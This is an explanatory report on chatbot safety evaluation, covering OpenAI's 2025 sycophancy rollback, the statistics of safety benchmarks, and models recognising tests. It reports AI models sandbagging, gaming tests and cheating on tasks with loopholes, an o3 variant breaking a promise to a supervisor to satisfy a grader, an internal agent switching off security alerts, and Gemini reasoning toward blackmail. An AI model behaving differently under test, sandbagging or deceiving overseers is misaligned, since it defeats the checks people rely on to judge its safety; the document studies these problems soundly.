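A defender of fast releases could argue that the release process worked, because OpenAI monitored the update, saw a problem within three days and reversed the update within five. Real use also exposes faults that no tester has imagined, and OpenAI says that its evaluations won't catch everything.

But OpenAI caught this fault quickly because it was blatant and users complained. A milder version might have earned more thumbs-up ratings and fewer complaints, and a monitoring system built on those ratings would have recorded it as an improvement. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to complain, because someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms has little reason to report the answer.

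The number of users matters too. If the update had led one user in a million to do something irreversible, as many as 500 people could have done so before OpenAI withdrew it. Releasing it to 1% of users first would have cut that number to about five. But a company that expands gradually, as Waymo did, still has to look for the right problems. The A/B test was already a small release, and it didn't reveal the sycophancy because OpenAI was measuring users' approval.

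Quick withdrawal is an adequate remedy when the harm shows up fast, is minor or reversible, and stops when the company restores the old version. Irritating praise and a clumsy change of tone meet all three conditions. Bad advice meets them only in part. A user told that a poor business plan is brilliant can still drop it, but withdrawing the model doesn't tell the user that the advice was wrong. Withdrawal comes too late for someone who has already died by suicide or decided to stop essential medication. It also works poorly for dependence or delusions that build over months, because the company may not see them until long after it has decided that the release went well.

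For a rollback to work, the previous version also has to be safe. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but that version had never gone through a release test for sycophancy either. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists later scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where a lower score means less sycophancy. If the GPT-4o in that comparison resembles the version OpenAI restored, the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left a fair amount.

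Delaying this update by a week would have done very little harm, unlike delaying a safe driverless car. Users would only have kept the earlier version, which they got back anyway.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

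These promises address all three faults, but the one about blocking launches leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI didn't say what score would stop a release, how many testers would have to object, or who could overrule them. If any objection were enough, few updates would be released. A more workable rule would require a targeted test after an objection, and a written explanation from anyone who launches despite a bad result.

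A sycophancy test now exists, and GPT-5 did better on it than GPT-4o, according to scores listed by Wizwand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* and *GPT-5.6*, both release documents from 2026, also report results on conversations modeled on difficult examples from actual ChatGPT traffic, which are closer to real use than a list of invented prompts. OpenAI introduced these tests because its models had come close to the top score on the older ones. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't indicate how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

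The main score in those tests is the share of replies that contain no content disallowed by OpenAI's policies. It should catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It could easily miss one that praises a reckless investment or tells an angry user to quit a job that night, because neither reply necessarily breaks a content rule. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

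OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the context of a conversation rather than an explicit request. These cases are closer to the fault of April 2025, when the problem often came from what the user already believed or felt. But improvement on the previous model isn't a launch-blocking criterion, and the April update also looked like an improvement by the measures OpenAI was using at the time.

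## Chatbot safety benchmarks: what a result with no harmful answers proves

The sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025 would have been a safety benchmark. To run a benchmark, a tester sends a chatbot a fixed set of prompts, a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the tester reports the share marked harmful. The judge is usually another language model, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, has 313 prompts, including one that asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. HarmBench has 400 prompts and AdvBench has 520.

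Developers publish safety test results when they release a model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that broke its usage policy, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. On some tests, a model gives no harmful answers at all. How strongly that result supports the model's safety depends on how often an unsafe model would also give no harmful answers.

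### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of prompts of some kind, and a safe model to a smaller share *p*<sub>0</sub>. The unsafe model gets through one prompt without a harmful answer with probability 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>, and through *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. Dividing this by the same probability for the safe model gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

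$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

The odds of danger are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Multiplying the odds before the test by Λ gives the odds after it.

Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is

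$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

If one model in five is unsafe to begin with, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 20% to 16%, because the unsafe model would also produce a clean result 59% of the time. Even the weak test in the earlier worked example gave stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.63.

The same benchmark is much more useful for a common harm. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, a result with no harmful answers on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 1.8%. The same result on 138 prompts would halve the odds that it is dangerous.

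These figures depend partly on what counts as safe. If the safe model never gave a harmful answer, a clean result at the 0.1% rate would have a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the chance that the model is dangerous would be 13% instead of 20%, which is still far from proof of safety.

A single harmful answer can be harder to interpret than a clean result. At the 1% rate, an unsafe model gives about five harmful answers in 520 on average, and a safe one gives between two and three. Seeing only one therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about seven. At the 0.1% rate, seeing one raises those odds by about half. But one dangerous set of instructions that testers can reproduce is enough to show that a model can produce them, however many harmless answers came before.

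### Why rare harms escape

When harms are rare, the number of prompts needed to divide the odds of danger by a factor *k* is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln k}{p_1 - p_0}$$

A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures, again with the safe rate at half the unsafe one, are:

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to divide them by 10 | Prompts to divide them by 100 |
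|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to high-stakes decisions. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should release it only if the evidence divides those odds by at least 100. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at a harm rate of 1% but less than a quarter of the number needed at 0.1%.

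Rare harms matter because so many people use chatbots. If a million requests of some dangerous kind arrive each day and 0.01% of the answers are harmful, that makes 100 harmful answers a day. A clean result on 520 prompts would have a ratio of 0.97 for that harm, so it would provide almost no evidence about it.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most a tester could realistically use. With that many prompts, a result with no harmful answers can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about one in 72,000. Nobody knows whether the harms that worry people most, such as help with biological weapons, are that rare, because their rates are largely unmeasured.

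The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and computing power alone would allow more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, generated 10,000 answers to each of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, or more than three million per model. But those were repeated answers to the same prompts, and writing 100,000 prompts that really differ from each other is much harder.

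The judge's errors also matter more as harms get rarer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for the share of answers that an imperfect judge will flag:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true harm rate}$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers (its true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). It would flag 1.09% of answers from a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, and 1.04% from a model with a harm rate of 0.05%. The first model gives harmful answers twice as often, but the two flag rates are nearly equal because most of the flagged answers are false positives.

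People can find the answers that the judge flagged by mistake by rereading all the flagged ones, about 1,000 out of 100,000. They are unlikely to reread the other 99,000 to find the harmful answers it missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both kinds of error from a sample of answers labeled by people, and then correct the reported rate. For a rare harm, though, the sample may contain too few harmful answers to show how many the judge misses.

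### Where independence fails

The formula for a result with no harmful answers assumes that each prompt is an independent test of the model. But benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, written from one template or paraphrased from each other. A model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others, so the others add little evidence that it is safe.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* for families of *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ*. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Those 153 are barely enough to halve the odds at a harm rate of 1%, while 520 independent prompts would have divided them by nearly 14. This correction is only approximate for a result with no failures, but similar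 prompts always make such a result easier to get.

Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be harmless. Angell and colleagues first collected a single answer to each StrongREJECT prompt, using a setting in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They then collected 10,000 answers to each prompt using ordinary random sampling.

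| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, one attempt | Prompts with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% in the last column is the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, not the share of its answers that were harmful. For some prompts, it may have given only one harmful answer in 10,000. But a person who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and the single-attempt test is a poor guide to which models would keep refusing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on that test but were ten percentage points apart on the repeated-attempt test. Both are small models with downloadable weights, so the figures don't apply to the largest commercial chatbots.

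Testers who collect several answers per prompt have to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but nobody outside the company can work out the rate per answer because the document didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

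Better sampling can reduce the work of finding rare failures. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a version of each model that they had altered to be less safe, then adjusted for the difference. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, which lowers the limit by about one row in the table of prompts needed. The method requires access to the model's internals and estimates the risk only for prompts that somebody has already written.

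In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched directly for harmful answers to a given prompt and added up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the model's harm rate on that prompt. It can prove that a model is dangerous even when ordinary sampling has found no harmful answers, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

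### Why a discriminating tester beats a longer list

Determined testers find failures that fixed prompts miss. When they find none, that can also be much stronger evidence of safety than a benchmark result with no harmful answers, provided that they would usually find failures in an unsafe model and usually find none in a safe one.

If a team of experts would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. If another team would break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, five separate failures would give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Kaur made up these rates for illustration, and no published red team is known to have either set of rates.

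Both teams succeed equally often against unsafe models. Developers often report only the attack success rate, and readers can't use it to tell the teams apart. To interpret a failed attack, readers also need to know how often the team succeeds against acceptably safe models.

Developers need reference models to measure how much it proves when a testing team finds no harmful answers. A developer can build a model with a known flaw and see how often the team finds it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. It is harder to measure how often the team finds nothing in a safe model, because that requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. If a model behaves differently when tested, finding no harmful answers is also weaker evidence of safety than these rates imply.

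The number of trials is also easy to overstate. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt has to start afresh, with a different person and no shared notes. Even then, two teams with the same training may overlook the same weakness, so their failures would not be fully independent.

### What the prompts leave out

A tester with enough independent prompts can still draw the wrong conclusion if those prompts don't represent the harm in question. Few benchmark designers choose prompts in a way that would ensure they do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. At least 27% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions were readily available.

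These choices undermine the statistics, so some of the 16% of articles that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests may not have used them meaningfully. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the first but not on the second.

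Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% concerned alignment. Many of the articles on alignment tried to measure something with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately, so small differences in the percentages don't mean much.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they cover less than the term "safety" suggests. In 68% of them, the model sees one isolated message and gives one answer. Such a test can't detect a chatbot that gradually reinforces a user's delusion. The review also found that 81% test only for risks researchers already knew about, and that 79% report results mainly or entirely as a pass or fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish a slightly harmful answer from a catastrophic one.

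Some developers now test chatbots on more than single exchanges. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking in simulated conversations and checked every reply for violations, not just the last. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 from both single exchanges and longer conversations. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it receives on the company's own site than without them.

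A single benchmark score can combine several behaviors. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of prompts from HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks with a public leaderboard run by Stanford. On three of the sets, almost every model passed almost every prompt, so those sets no longer separated one model from another. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation in its results to study.

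HarmBench appears to measure more than a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers used results from 81 models and 398 prompts to predict which prompts each model would pass, holding back some of the results to check the predictions. Giving each model three numbers instead of one reduced the prediction error by about a fifth. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

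Copyright was the least related to the other two, probably because a model's ability to reproduce a book depends on what it memorized. Yet copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 prompts. Two models could each fail 131 prompts and get the same score, a 67% pass rate, with very different results outside copyright. The first might fail every copyright prompt and 31 of the other 298 (about 10%). The second might pass every copyright prompt and fail 131 of the other 298 (44%). Anyone worried about violence or cybercrime would strongly prefer the first.

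The audit has limits. Two language models judged the answers instead of HarmBench's own classifier, and the 81 models were not a random sample. When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved the predictions, but by much less.

A result with no harmful answers on all of HarmBench partly avoids this problem, because the model has passed every part. But the evidence for each part comes only from that part's prompts, and only 56 prompts concern chemical or biological harm. By the rule of three, no failures in 56 prompts rules out only harm rates above about 5%, and this is one of the categories where even a very low rate could be unacceptable.

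### How the judge changes the result

Scores also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all base their categories on AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer (the judge model, its instructions and its pass mark) and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer.

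Benchmark scorers can disagree widely about the same answers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked about 12% of them unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any attempt to answer as a failure, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details.

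Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread (standard deviation) was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. But scorers had the larger effect in only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". They have stronger evidence that scorers matter a great deal, whether or not they matter more than prompts.

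The choice of benchmark affected some models' rankings more than others. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Benchmarks also agreed much more on fraud than on privacy, where it is often unclear whether an answer explains a danger or helps someone cause it.

A developer could therefore get a clean result by choosing a scorer that overlooks borderline answers. An insensitive scorer also makes each clean result weaker evidence. If the true harm rate is 1% and the scorer catches only half of the harmful answers, a tester needs 277 clean results instead of 138 to halve the odds.

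A stricter scorer, one that also counts partial hints as harmful, can help testers study a harm that is too rare to show up in most tests. Suppose a chatbot gives detailed instructions for a weapon in one answer in 100,000, but partial hints in one in 500. A few thousand prompts could provide good evidence about the hints. To apply that evidence to the full instructions, a tester would have to show that models that give fewer hints also give full instructions less often.

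### Near worthless, or sound for common harms

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* concludes that current benchmarks are "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety" and can create a false sense of security. Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call them close to worthless, and argues that they can provide good evidence about common harms. *EvalSafetyGap* takes a position between the two, arguing that scores remain useful evidence but need checks on what they measure.

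Kaur's arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that a benchmark can have enough prompts. Kaur also requires that the prompts represent real use and that good behavior carries over to new wording. There is less reason to believe that current benchmarks meet those conditions. A comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. But those messages came from ordinary users, and the prompts may be more like real attacks. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

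Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a harm rate well below 1% on a benchmark's wording and well above 1% on the wording people actually use.

A result with no harmful answers can show that a model rarely gives a certain kind of harmful answer to requests like those in the test, as long as the scorer works. This is a narrower claim than "this model rarely causes common harms", but it is still useful. The sycophancy of April 2025 was a common fault, and a few hundred well-chosen conversations would probably have revealed it. A benchmark is also easy to rerun after every update, so it is a good way to detect when a model has become worse.

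The pessimistic reading is right about rare and catastrophic harms, and Kaur largely agrees with it on this point. When a harm is too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, Kaur recommends that the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of building a larger benchmark.

Developers' reports don't yet make these distinctions easy to see. Kaur examined nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful answers and the exact number of trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

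Developers could make their reports more informative with little extra work. If a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the developer could report that the model's harm rate on similar prompts is probably below one in 174, along with how often the judge misses a harmful answer.

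## AI models that recognize when they are being tested

A harm rate measured on a benchmark applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Many models can now recognize when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model answers differently when it recognizes a test, adding more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

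Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of some kind of request in real use. It recognizes 90% of a benchmark's prompts as test prompts and answers all of those harmlessly. The measured harm rate is then

$$(1-0.9)\times 1\% = 0.1\%$$

With 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.05% to 0.18%. With a million prompts, it would narrow to 0.094% to 0.106% but still be off from the true rate by a factor of ten. A tester who knew the 90% figure could correct for it, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

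Awareness can also distort tests of ability. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which could inflate its score.

On a test of dangerous abilities, the greater concern is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose and so looks safer than it is. Google DeepMind's safety case (its structured argument for safety) for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

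### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before OpenAI released it. In the main test, Apollo gave the model questions and a reason to score below 50%, since a high score might lead OpenAI to train the ability out of the model or block its release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% correctly and got everything right in two other sandbagging tests. Its predecessor GPT-5 had underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

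Apollo also examined the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In 52% of the samples that included the incentive, this reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that the model interpreted the task as an alignment test, compared with 0% of the samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5.5 has the ability in question, since a model can hide knowledge more easily than it can fake it. They are also evidence against the idea that it deliberately underperforms whenever a high score would have bad consequences for it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concludes there was "little behavioral evidence" of sandbagging.

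When a model shows signs of recognizing a sandbagging test, it is harder to conclude from a pass that the model doesn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, outside the test. A model that sandbags only when it thinks nobody is checking would also answer correctly once it recognized the test. In those samples, such a model is about as likely to pass as one that never sandbags, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

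GPT-5.5 wrote that it suspected a test in 52% of samples, but this doesn't prove that the suspicion caused its correct answers. Even if every wrong answer came from the other 48% of samples, the model would have answered correctly in about 99% of that group. This is the most reassuring part of the result, as long as the model wrote down its suspicions whenever it had them.

The 0% result suggests that the incentive itself revealed to the model that it was being tested. A better test would need to give the model a reason to underperform that could also come up in ordinary work, but such reasons are hard to invent.

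Apollo didn't reach a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's release document, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but did see a lot of explicit evaluation awareness. Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

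Most published figures on test awareness count how often a model mentions that it is being tested, because mentions are the easiest sign to measure. These counts can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so, and can include cases where it mentions the test but behaves no differently. Across Apollo's tests, the share of samples in which the model voiced awareness rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5.

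The trend then reversed with GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have become worse at spotting tests, or it may have stopped writing down when it noticed them. The news site Forkast claimed that the model had learned to keep its awareness internal, but the drop in mentions doesn't prove that.

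In June 2026, Neo Research, an AI safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could also detect safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that their awareness had risen from near zero to close to the level of US models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness. This is almost three times GPT-5.5's score, but the two aren't comparable because the labs used different tests. Neo Research also found that the models adjusted their behavior, but the 60% doesn't measure by how much.

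Testers have to look at a model's internal activity to find awareness of a test that the model doesn't mention. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

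In one experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that at least some of its good behavior in tests depended on recognizing them.

An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) used a task built to tempt models into cheating and added one line at the start describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

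Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. But when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task whose scoring happened to have a loophole, the model exploited the loophole. A developer who looked only at the tasks designed to tempt the model could easily conclude that it had stopped cheating.

### When models do worse in tests

An OpenAI study published on November 3, 2026 found that tests made models look less safe than they were in real use, the opposite of what the evidence above suggests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks in which they came across a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six had lower success rates in the tests.

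Hsu and Arnesen suspect that the models misjudge what a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. When the researchers told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but 18% of the time when told it was about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

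Neither number estimates how the model behaves at work, where nobody announces that a warning is coming. The experiment is good evidence that a stated objective can change an agent's behavior. The evidence that wrong guesses cause the gap in ordinary tests is weaker, because it rests on a pattern across six models. The test situations may also have been harder than the real ones. Telling the agent "this is an evaluation" had no measurable effect, possibly because it already suspected a test.

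Other research also suggests that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognizes the test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game, it acted less ethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution. In about 70% of the samples in which GPT-5.6 tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely mistaken about what the test measured, Forkast reported.

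*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper by Apollo and OpenAI, measured the influence of perceived purpose more directly. According to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026), the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's leaders value honesty but that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file and got a coding task that required editing it.

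A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In both cases, it followed the grader over the company's leaders. A test that visibly rewards honesty would therefore be weak evidence of how honest such a model is when something else is rewarded.

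An error that makes models look worse than they are is still a problem. A developer might spend months training away a fault that exists only in tests, and the next model's error could go the other way. *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats models' awareness of being tested as a threat to how well results from OpenAI's fixed tests apply outside them. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI reported that each new generation of its models shows more of this awareness. Training seems to contribute to this. In March, Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation over the course of reinforcement learning to improve their capabilities.

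### More realistic tests and real conversations

Testers can remove obvious clues, such as invented company names or tools that return implausible data, but the situation itself is harder to disguise. No responsible tester would give a model a real chance to sabotage a power grid, so a model could treat any apparent chance to do so as a sign of a test.

Testers also struggle to tell whether a test is realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize it. They can count how often the model mentions being tested, or look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating either measure requires data from real use, which the test was supposed to replace.

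OpenAI avoids part of the problem by testing new models on real user conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method, in which the company removes identifying details from recent conversations and has a new model continue them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply and used software to label the results.

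The method has limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. People's use of chatbots changes over time, and it is difficult to recreate the full range of contexts and environments in which they are used. Rare harms also remain hard to find. By the rule of three, finding no harmful reply in 100,000 replayed conversations rules out only rates above about 3 in 100,000.

Replaying a single reply also can't expose a failure that develops over hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. SEIKOURI describes an agent used inside OpenAI that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not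 to send Slack messages. A tester would have been unlikely to anticipate that misunderstanding.

Independent testers usually have no access to private conversations. OpenAI tested whether public ones could be used instead, using about 100,000 from the WildChat collection. It had five of its models write new final replies for these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behavior with its best estimates of the rates in real use. Older conversations may not reveal current failures, so outsiders would need this kind of comparison to know how much to trust results from public conversations.

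After releasing a model, developers can compare its test results with its behavior in use, and OpenAI has begun tracking the difference. The comparison comes too late to inform the decision to release that model, but it can show which tests to trust for the next one. It is less useful if the next model recognizes tests that its predecessor mistook for real use.

### Reading the model's reasoning

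Without access to GPT-5.5's reasoning, Apollo would have seen only a score of 99.6%. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR, another evaluation organization, such access since GPT-5. They can use it to tell when a model has recognized a test, but only if the model's written reasoning mentions it. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that methods for monitoring AI models are developing too slowly to keep up with them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

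Developers could train models to stop mentioning tests, but that might only hide the models' awareness of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), sees no clear solution that avoids this risk.

Suppressing a model's internal awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is more promising because it doesn't rely on what the model says. A developer could run the same audit with and without the suppression and publish the difference in results, which would supply much of what cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2. The method still depends on finding the right internal patterns, and altering them may change other behavior.

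Outside testers can do little of this from a finished model alone. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its access.

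## Tests for help with biological weapons: deciding when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean recruiting people to build one. Real-world data doesn't help much either. Waymo can count crashes, but biological attacks are so rare that years would probably pass without one even if chatbots made them easier.

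Testers therefore use dangerous-capability tests, which measure abilities that an attacker would need. There are four main kinds, each closer to the real outcome and usually slower to run than the one before:

- Knowledge questions compare the model's answers with those of experts.
- In expert review, specialists question the model for days and judge how much it would help an attacker.
- In planning trials, volunteers write a plan with or without the model, and graders mark it.
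- In laboratory trials, novices do supervised practical work with harmless materials, with or without AI.

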